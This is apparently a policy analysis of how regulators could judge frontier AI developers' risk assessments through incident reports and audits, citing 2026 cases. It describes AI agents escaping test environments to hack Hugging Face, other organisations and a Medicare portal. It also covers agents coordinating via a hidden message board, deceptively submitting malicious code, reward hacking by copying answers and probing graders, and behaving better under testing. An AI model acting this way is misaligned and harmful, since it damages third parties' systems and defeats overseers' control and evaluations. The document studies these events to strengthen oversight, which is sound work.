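New York came close to a broader rule. Before it was amended, the state's RAISE bill counted some events as "safety incidents" even if nobody was hurt. A model acting on its own without a user's request could qualify, as could a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and signed an amendment, negotiated with lawmakers, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act uses California's definition.

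Incidents inside a company can count under the state laws if they meet the definition, and the reporting forms include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. Large developers also send each state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Code defines "use" to include a signatory's own use of its model, and the reporting duty lasts for the model's whole lifecycle. It is less clear how this applies to a research prototype that the developer never intends to put on the market.

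### How bad an incident is and what it reveals

A serious incident can show that a model is dangerous without showing that its developer assesses risk unreliably. Suppose a developer writes that criminals will probably use its model in a damaging cyberattack within a year, explains why it considers the risk acceptable, and the attack happens. The regulator might conclude that nobody should accept such a risk, but the attack gives her no reason to doubt the developer's ability to estimate it. If the developer instead wrote that it was practically impossible for a test agent to get into a stranger's server, and one does, she has good reason to doubt the developer's other estimates, even if the agent did no harm.

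For each incident, the regulator should ask whether the developer predicted the event in its assessment, rated it unlikely or never considered it. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a developer's estimate of the annual risk of an agent escaping from a test is right, and a 10% chance that the true risk is one in ten. However much harm the agent does afterwards, an escape raises the probability that the estimate was wrong from 10% to about 92% if the estimate was one in 1,000, but only to about 18% if it was one in 20.

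If a developer never considered the event, the regulator has no estimate to check and has to ask whether the developer should have made one. The regulator can look at the developer's logs and at earlier incidents at its competitors. Signatories of the Code write scenarios of how each systemic risk they identify might materialise, and the regulator can compare these dated scenarios with the incident.

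This test gives developers a reason to rate every kind of accident as fairly likely, so that none can count as a surprise. The remedy is to require stronger safeguards when a developer gives a high estimate, as when it says it "cannot rule out" a capability.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* had rated it below the company's Critical level for cyber capability and reported that in testing it couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. When OpenAI previewed the model, it also warned that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using the model or combining it with other tools.

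The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Agents running on Sol and an unreleased research model escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

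Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI attributed the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, crediting its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity (OpenAI, 2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

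The incident doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about Sol, because the research model was the primary driver of the intrusion. OpenAI had not published a risk assessment of that model alongside Sol's. If OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk of using the research model internally, SB 53 would have required it to send California a summary, but the state exempts those summaries from public records requests. The incident also doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards for released products work, because the company had left them off to measure the models' full ability.

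The incident is much stronger evidence about OpenAI's judgement of its test environment. OpenAI described that environment as "highly isolated" and had allowed the agents to use the network only to install software through an internal service. It had therefore considered the risk of agents reaching the internet and, in effect, rated it unlikely. But in late May an internal team saw agents going online without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

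OpenAI conceded in its technical report that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools were unavailable or didn't work. In one case, an agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a positive reward. An assessor checking whether its agents would stay inside their test environment could have looked for such rewards in training.

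The evidence about the warning signs comes from OpenAI itself, because the outside investigators worked within limits agreed with the company. Under those limits, they did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation worked (Redwood Research, 2026).

The Code calls for signatories to report a serious cyberattack involving their models within five days. The American definition would probably not have covered the attack, even if all three state laws had been in force, because it caused no known deaths or injuries and no damage on the scale of $1 billion. A prosecutor could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but would also have to show that the way they did so demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

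### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. It checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations across six runs, about one run in 23,500.

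The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in a test environment run by a contractor. In their fictional scenario, the secret they had to find was on another machine on the network. This was safe only if every machine the models could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic had switched off its usual classifiers and monitoring for misuse, but the models still had their safety training.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations and the contractor, Irregular, on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, and two of the organisations said they had not detected the activity, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports. Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

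How badly this reflects on Anthropic as an assessor depends on what it did before April to make sure that the test network was closed. If it asked Irregular, checked the answer and found nothing wrong, it had reasonable evidence for rating a breach unlikely. If it assumed that Irregular had closed the network, it never properly considered the risk. The regulator could settle this by asking for the contract, the test plan and any records of checks on the environment. The regulator should also count in Anthropic's favour that it searched for incidents that nobody had accused it of causing.

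According to Axios, Meta also disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing before release. That case and one at Google both involved the contractor Irregular. If a single contractor's mistake made the incidents at all three companies possible, a regulator should inspect the contractor and alert every developer that uses it, rather than treat the incidents as three independent signs of poor judgement. The developers still have some responsibility, because each chose the contractor and could have checked which systems its own models could reach.

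### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, so by June the company had reason to think an agent could enter an outside system. Whether OpenAI made a further error in the portal case depends on how it assessed those agents' access to real systems after the May warning. If it had not updated its assessment, the portal case would be a second consequence of the same failure to act on evidence.

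OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia about the access if it learned of it on 31 August, and as many as 40 if it learned on 1 August. A developer could meet every deadline in the reporting rules compared above without a foreign government such as Australia's learning that an AI agent had been in its systems. Developers report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national competent authorities under the Code, and to agencies in California, New York and Illinois under the state laws.

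### Why penalising incidents could suppress reports

Most of what the public knows about these incidents came from the developers. Two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing, and outsiders could not see the alert that OpenAI received on 27 June. If each reported incident brought a developer closer to losing its permission to assess its own risks, the developer would have reasons to search its logs less, interpret the definition of an incident narrowly and keep quiet in doubtful cases. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had the best chance of keeping its permission if it had never begun its review.

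A simple calculation shows how strong these incentives could be. Let *L* be what a reported incident costs the developer in lost permission and delayed releases, and let *p* be the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway. If it does, the developer pays *L* plus a penalty *F* for hiding it. On average, reporting is cheaper only if

*F > L × (1 − p) / p*.

If one in five hidden incidents is discovered, the penalty for hiding one has to be more than four times the cost of reporting it to deter a developer. A near miss that only the developer can see might have a one-in-20 chance of exposure, and the penalty would then have to be more than 19 times the cost. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report is $1 million per violation. If the chance of exposure is one in five and reporting an incident would delay a release at a cost of $100 million, the penalty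 would have to be more than $400 million, or 400 times that maximum.

The calculation leaves out reputation, conscience and staff who might talk. SB 53 makes exposure more likely by requiring large developers to give employees who deal with such risks a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. A regulator can also encourage reporting by lowering its cost to the company. If a report led only to a review that cost the company $200,000, the existing $1 million penalty would be enough to offset that cost at a one-in-five chance of exposure.

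The state laws already weaken one disincentive to report by keeping the reports confidential. Officials publish only anonymised totals, from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. But the public can't tell which developer had the incidents, so only officials can use the reports to decide whether to keep relying on a particular company.

A recital in the Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A regulator could apply the same principle to permissions, so that filing a report never counted against a developer, while still considering what the report contained. If a report filed on time showed that the developer had ignored two internal warnings, that would still be evidence about its judgement.

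### A trigger for late and concealed reports

A regulator could reserve the harshest consequence for silence:

*A developer must report every serious incident or near miss to the regulator, and to anyone whose systems its model entered, within five days of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. A full report on time leads at most to a review, and only if the developer's assessment had rated the event unlikely or never considered it. A late report always leads to a review. If the developer knowingly withholds an incident or a material fact about it, the regulator suspends her reliance.*

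The five days come from the Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and the reasonable-belief test comes from New York and Illinois. A near miss would need a narrower definition than the Code's. For agents, the rule could cover any run in which a model reached a network or system it had no permission to use.

OpenAI promptly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, a day after attributing the attack to its agents. Under this trigger, however, the events of May and June would have counted as near misses. A report on the June alert would have been due by 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A regulator who received it might have asked why the evaluation was still running. OpenAI's failure to report would have led to a review even if the agents had never gained access to another company's systems.

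Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents and published its findings on the sixth day. Whether it met the deadline would depend on when it told the regulator. But it had held the transcripts since the spring. If the reporting period starts only when someone reads the evidence, a developer can avoid the deadline by leaving the evidence unread. The trigger would therefore need to include a duty to search test records at set intervals. This is feasible, since Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look.

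The Medicare report was late on any plausible reading of the August date, because even the shortest possible delay was twice the limit. The delay justifies a review but doesn't prove concealment, since OpenAI might have spent the time confirming what its agents had done. To justify suspension, the regulator would need evidence, such as messages between the security team and senior managers, that people at the company knew enough to report and decided not to.

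A developer that promptly reports an incident wouldn't lose its permission before someone had examined why the incident happened. Some people will object that a developer could then cause a disaster and face only a review. But the regulator would still need powers to restrict or withdraw the model, even after a prompt report, and the developer could still lose its permission if the reviewer found that its assessments were unreliable.

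### What the FAA took back from Boeing

In American aviation, the regulator has withdrawn a delegated task after serious incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can let a manufacturer's employees do some certification work on its behalf, such as issuing the airworthiness certificate that confirms each new aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly.

After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. Boeing kept building both aircraft while FAA inspectors issued the certificates. In September 2025, the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue certificates for some aircraft of both types, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

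The FAA's handling of Boeing is evidence that a regulator can take back one task without closing the company, keep it for years and return it in stages. When the company and the regulator's inspectors alternate the work, the regulator can compare their decisions before trusting the company with more. The 787 case shows that the regulator doesn't have to wait for a fatal accident to act.

The FAA took back from Boeing the authority to certify individual 737 MAX aircraft, but the MAX's most notorious fault was in its design. A flight-control system that could repeatedly push the nose down contributed to both crashes. An inspector could have confirmed that each aircraft matched the approved design without noticing that the design was dangerous, so taking back this authority did not address poor judgement about a new system.

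Assessing a new frontier model is more like judging a new aircraft design than checking a finished aircraft against its drawings, because there is no approved version to compare the model with. If the developer's assessment is wrong, every copy will have the same dangerous capabilities. An AI regulator that stopped relying on developers' assessments would need people who could judge an unfamiliar model's capabilities and safeguards themselves, which is much harder than checking a finished aircraft. The Boeing precedent would fit better if the regulator took back a narrower task, such as confirming before each release that a developer had installed the safeguards described in its assessment.

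## Audit findings

An auditor can look for faults in a developer's risk assessments without waiting for an incident to expose them. What a regulator can conclude from the audit depends on how much the developer let the auditor see and how independent the auditor is of the developer.

### What an auditor can examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction.

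To check whether a model has a capability that its developer judged absent, auditors need the version that the developer assessed, preferably with its filters off and its raw reasoning visible. They also need to know something about how the developer trained it.

Auditors who examine systems look at the software around the model, such as filters, monitoring tools and test environments. To do this, they need accounts inside the company's network and permission to attack it. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, has done some of this work. Its *Updates* lists two exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

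Governance covers who makes safety decisions and on what evidence. To audit it, auditors need meeting records, drafts of risk reports, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. These sources might explain why OpenAI's staff let a hacking evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, which no test of a model could do.

Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. For example, a filter might block every dangerous request in a test while the company leaves it switched off for some users. Something like this happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon filters were off for contractors for eleven months, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk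 report. An auditor who tested only the filters could have passed them throughout that time.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company. The last column of the table shows what this implies for a regulator.

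| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in January 2026 | Claims an auditor could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI | Whether a report's conclusion follows from the evidence in it; whether a model reaches a stated score |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Whether the developer followed its own framework and repaired earlier faults; whether its reports match its records |
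| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller view of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible | Whether the developer left out relevant models, tests or incidents |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Whether the records themselves are complete and genuine |

Refuting a claim takes less assurance than confirming one. An auditor at AAL-1 can refute a published score by finding a test log that contradicts it. To confirm that a developer has hidden nothing important, an auditor would need AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide. A regulator can therefore act on a contradiction found at any level, but can rely on a clean audit only for the claims that an audit at that level can confirm.

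Audit conclusions also go out of date, sometimes within days, as companies change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

### Ranking the findings

Some findings cast doubt on every future assessment by a developer, while others show only that it broke a rule. The ranking below, which no law adopts, starts with the findings most relevant to whether the developer can reliably assess its own risks.

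| Finding | What it mainly concerns | Reasonable consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A knowingly false statement about a material fact | Reliability | Suspension |
| Refusal of access | Reliability, because nobody can check it | Suspension until the developer gives access |
| An earlier finding left unrepaired | Reliability, if the fault affects assessments | Review, then suspension if the developer misses a second deadline |
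| Disagreement with the overall risk conclusion | Possibly reliability | Review |
| A breach of the developer's own framework | Usually compliance | A penalty, plus a review if the breach affected an assessment |

A knowingly false statement by the developer ranks as the most serious audit finding because good testing can't make up for it. The auditor would have to show that someone at the company knew the statement was false, for example with a message sent before it was published. An honest error that the developer corrects should rank much lower.

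Refusing an auditor access must have consequences for the developer at least as severe as those of the worst finding the auditor could have made. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would simply refuse. Refusal is the easiest of the five to establish, since the auditor asked for something by a certain date and either got it or didn't. A company may have good security reasons for not sending out a file, but it can let the auditor read the file on its premises. Withholding the file from the public doesn't count as refusal, provided the auditor and the regulator can see it.

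A developer that leaves a fault unrepaired after an audit can no longer say that it didn't know about it. The regulator still has to consider whether the fault makes the developer's tests less reliable. A company that has twice failed to publish its framework on time has broken the rules, but its tests may be excellent. If it has twice failed to record how many attempts it gave a model, its claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability are no more reliable than they were before the first audit.

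Competent people can disagree about a risk that nobody has measured well, so a developer shouldn't lose its permission just because one auditor disagrees with its conclusion. The disagreement does justify asking both sides what evidence would change their minds.

Breaches of a developer's own framework come last because many are about paperwork, and because they depend on what the developer chose to promise. If any breach could lead to revocation, developers would promise less. Skipping a test that the framework requires before release is much more serious, because the developer assessed the risk without evidence it had considered necessary.

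### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, METR (2025), covered a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own. The later reviews contain disagreements that a regulator could have used.

In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It was less sure that Anthropic's tests would have caught a problem. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

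The disagreement in May was sharper. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate this work in key fields and was not very close to doing so. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results could not distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 1% from one who thought it was 45%.

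Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could speed up research dramatically and dangerously while people still chose its direction.

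METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests and months of public use suggested that the model couldn't automate research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

This case shows a weakness in using disagreement with the overall conclusion as a trigger. METR grades issues as minor, significant or critical, and calls them critical if they are severe enough to make it disagree with the key conclusion. It found no critical issues, so a trigger based on that grade would not have fired. METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but considered the report's evidence inadequate and its argument too weak to support the conclusion. The same argument might have led Anthropic to the same conclusion about a more capable model.

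A regulator deciding whether to rely on a developer's next report should ask auditors to grade separately whether they accept the developer's conclusion, given everything they know, and whether the developer's own evidence supports it. A failing grade on the evidence should trigger a review even if the auditors accept the conclusion.

The miscounted survey answer is a test case for a trigger based on false statements. METR called the error a significant issue, but dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR presented no evidence that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A trigger that suspended a developer for any inaccurate sentence would have treated this error the same way as a fabricated test result.

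METR did not examine the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had downgraded its own February safety verdict and disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters. Anyone who took METR's agreement in May as approval of the whole February report would have been reassured about a subject METR had not reviewed.

Two reviews of the August report followed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed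 its own early warning threshold.

"Plausible" is a good reason for a regulator to ask how Anthropic decided the matter, though it falls short of a finding that Anthropic misjudged the threshold. An early warning threshold is only useful if the company notices when it crosses it. Ajeya Cotra of METR was more definite. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed a threshold in its policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. That was her own reading of a companion study, and a regulator would need METR's evidence to check it.

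Most of the public can't check METR's findings about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies speed up their AI development too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood against its policy. That left the company to judge whether it had crossed the policy's threshold, after an outside reviewer had questioned its judgement.

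### What a bad finding leads to

Under every current audit arrangement, whether set in law or voluntary, a developer can still assess its own risks after a bad finding.

| Arrangement | Status | What follows an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with annual audits from 2028 | State officials can read the audit report, and the developer publishes a summary |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Law | Nothing automatic; developers need not hire an auditor |
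| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Nothing enforceable |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Voluntary practice | Publication |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Proposal | Publication |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | A federal centre could refer the matter for enforcement |

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third-party auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest.

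The audit mainly checks compliance, so a developer with poor tests could pass if its framework promised nothing better. The assessment of internal controls could reveal more about how the developer reaches its judgements, depending on how deeply auditors choose to look. The Attorney General might use an adverse report as evidence that a developer broke the law, but the analysis mentions no step that such a report would trigger automatically.

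The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is weaker still because it has no legal force, so a company could receive a damning audit and carry on as before.

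Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would make outside evaluation compulsory. Evaluators would read the unredacted risk report, publish a review of its reasoning and redactions, and state whether they disagreed with any key claim, especially the overall level of risk. They could also publish concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. In an essay released at the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. That penalty applies to dangerous models, not to developers that assess risk badly. Under the proposal, evaluators would respond to a bad assessment by publishing their criticism.

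The draft Great American AI Act, released by two members of Congress in June, connects audits to enforcement more directly. Licensed auditors would examine large frontier developers twice a year, and a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could refer their findings to the Attorney General or another agency. The center could also suspend or revoke an auditor's licence. The analysis lists no similar power to suspend or revoke a developer's right to assess itself.

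### California's rules for removing an auditor

SB 813 does set out reasons for withdrawing an official status, although the status belongs to auditors. The chaptered text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop procedures for suspending or terminating an independent verification organization. That is later than the May 2027 deadline in Mondaq's summary. The procedures must consider:

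- failures to adhere to appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the organization's application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- failure to maintain adequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls into question its integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The agency has to decide how many failures are too many and which of them should lead to termination, because the statute doesn't specify either.

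Rules against material misrepresentation would apply to developers almost word for word, with risk reports taking the place of audit reports. So would rules against inadequate documentation. If a developer hasn't kept its test logs, nobody can tell whether a missed capability came from weak testing or from misreporting. Missing records are also easy to verify, so inadequate documentation is one of the better candidates for a definite trigger.

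The item on standards would transfer only in part. A regulator can hold a developer to its own framework, but not to an agreed standard for assessing frontier models, because none exists. Until one does, the regulator could write minimum conditions into the permission itself.

Conflicts of interest can't work as a trigger because they would disqualify every developer from the start. Each has a financial interest in concluding that its product is safe enough to sell. A regulator could instead make some separation a condition of the permission, for example by barring the managers responsible for a launch date from editing the risk assessment. An auditor could find a breach of that condition.

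Conduct that calls a developer's competence into question is too broad a criterion to trigger any consequence automatically. It would be enough to justify opening a review, since no list can anticipate every kind of bad judgement.

Cybersecurity matters differently for auditors and developers. An auditor holds other companies' secrets, so a lapse may disqualify it however good its judgement is. METR (2026) reports that a flaw in one of its own applications, which was written with AI, left a system open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole a key and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR believes that the attacker reached no sensitive information, and it disclosed the incident itself. The theft is a reason to ask whether companies should trust METR with their files, but it has no bearing on whether METR was right about Anthropic's survey. Likewise, a break-in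 at a developer would count against its assessments mainly if it had assured the regulator that its defences would stop one.

### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor that relies on a developer for money, data or future invitations has reasons to be lenient. SB 813 lets an independent verification organization take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under the bill, the agency should also consider whether the organization has any "operational or management dependence" on that company.

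METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is for an auditor to avoid depending on the developer it investigates. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models because there were more than a thousand agent transcripts, too much for three people to read.

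The credits OpenAI supplied are a smaller problem than the help METR couldn't have bought. METR's *Updates* says that the organisation raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably have bought the credits itself. But OpenAI also chose the dates in scope, agreed the seven questions, provided the transcripts, switched off filters that had been blocking the analysis, and raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute.

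GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR checked samples by hand, but couldn't rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis. A model from another company would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts, unless the investigators had run an open model on OpenAI's premises.

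METR's safeguards include refusing funding from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, and its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation. METR also stated at the top of the report whether important redactions remained unexplained. When METR complained that the first set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much larger set.

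METR also says that it needs good relations with the companies, a pressure that these safeguards don't remove. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. Rules about payment wouldn't solve this problem, but an auditor with a legal right of entry would have less to fear from displeasing a company.

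Dependence of this kind weakens the evidence from clean audit reports more than from adverse ones. Suppose again that one developer in ten is careless, and that a fully independent auditor would report a serious fault at 80% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones. A clean report lowers the probability that the developer is careless from 10% to about 2%, and an adverse report raises it to about 47%. If the auditor keeps quiet about half of the serious faults it finds, a clean report lowers the probability only to about 7%. An adverse report still raises it to about 47%, because the auditor's silence halves the rate of adverse reports for careless and careful developers alike. A regulator can therefore give a dependent auditor's adverse reports full weight and its clean reports less.

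More access also helps, up to a point. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers access like that of its own employees, so they no longer had to rely on the company to choose documents for them. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with what it produces. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about numbers is fair. The regulator would need to know which parts of the company the six researchers had no time to examine.

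### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders without access also accuse developers of breaking their commitments. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cyber capability. The group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend) and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

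OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Its proxy tests and internal experts had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this.

The dispute is about what the framework meant and whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project could read the framework and the published test results, but it couldn't see how OpenAI had interpreted the clause before the release, or how well the proxy tests measured autonomy. An auditor with access to drafts and meeting records could find out. If OpenAI had settled on its interpretation before it knew how the model would score, the problem would be a badly written clause, which OpenAI could fix. If OpenAI first adopted the interpretation when the safeguards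 risked delaying the launch, the regulator would have reason to doubt how OpenAI applies its other thresholds.

If the regulator treated such an allegation as a finding, a rival or a campaign group could make a developer lose its permission by publishing a plausible accusation. But ignoring it would lose her the help of unpaid people who read developers' documents closely. An allegation should open a review when it names a specific commitment and a specific release and points to documents that appear to conflict, as the Midas Project's complaint did. The developer would then have a fixed time to produce its records, and only what the reviewer found in them would count against it.

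## Inconsistent, unreproducible or misreported assessments

People with no access to a developer can still compare its reports with one another, as The Midas Project did, or try to repeat its tests. Either exercise may turn up a discrepancy, which could come from any of four failures:

- Instability: the same test, run again on the same model in the same way, gives a different result.
- Unreproducibility: outsiders can't repeat the test from what the developer published.
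- A shifting standard: the developer changes its method or danger threshold between models without a good reason.
- Misreporting: the report misstates what the developer did.

A developer might report that its model completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks, below a danger threshold of 5. If a second batch of 10 produced 6 successes, the result would be unstable. If the report left out which tools the model had, nobody else could reproduce the test. If the threshold for the previous model was 3, the developer would have loosened its standard. And if the developer ran 30 attacks but reported only the 10 that looked safest, it would have misreported its results.

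Only misreporting can be evidence of dishonesty by itself. Results often vary between attempts at the same task because AI models choose their words partly at random. The developer is at fault if it reports a single number without saying how much that number might vary. An unreproducible result may still be accurate, and a new threshold may be better than the old one.

### Honest results that disagree

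METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On 26 June, METR (2026) published three estimates from the same runs, which differ only in how they treat attempts where the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count the attempt as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
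| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count the attempt as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Discarding these attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

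METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave Sol 11.3 hours, and METR published the results of two other scoring rules alongside it. If a regulator had drawn a danger line at 40 hours, Sol would have been below it under the standard method and above it under the other two, although nobody had misreported anything. A developer with no standing rule that saw all three figures and published only the lowest would deserve much less trust than METR, even though both would have reported 11.3 hours. The regulator therefore needs to know when the developer chose its scoring rule and what it left out.

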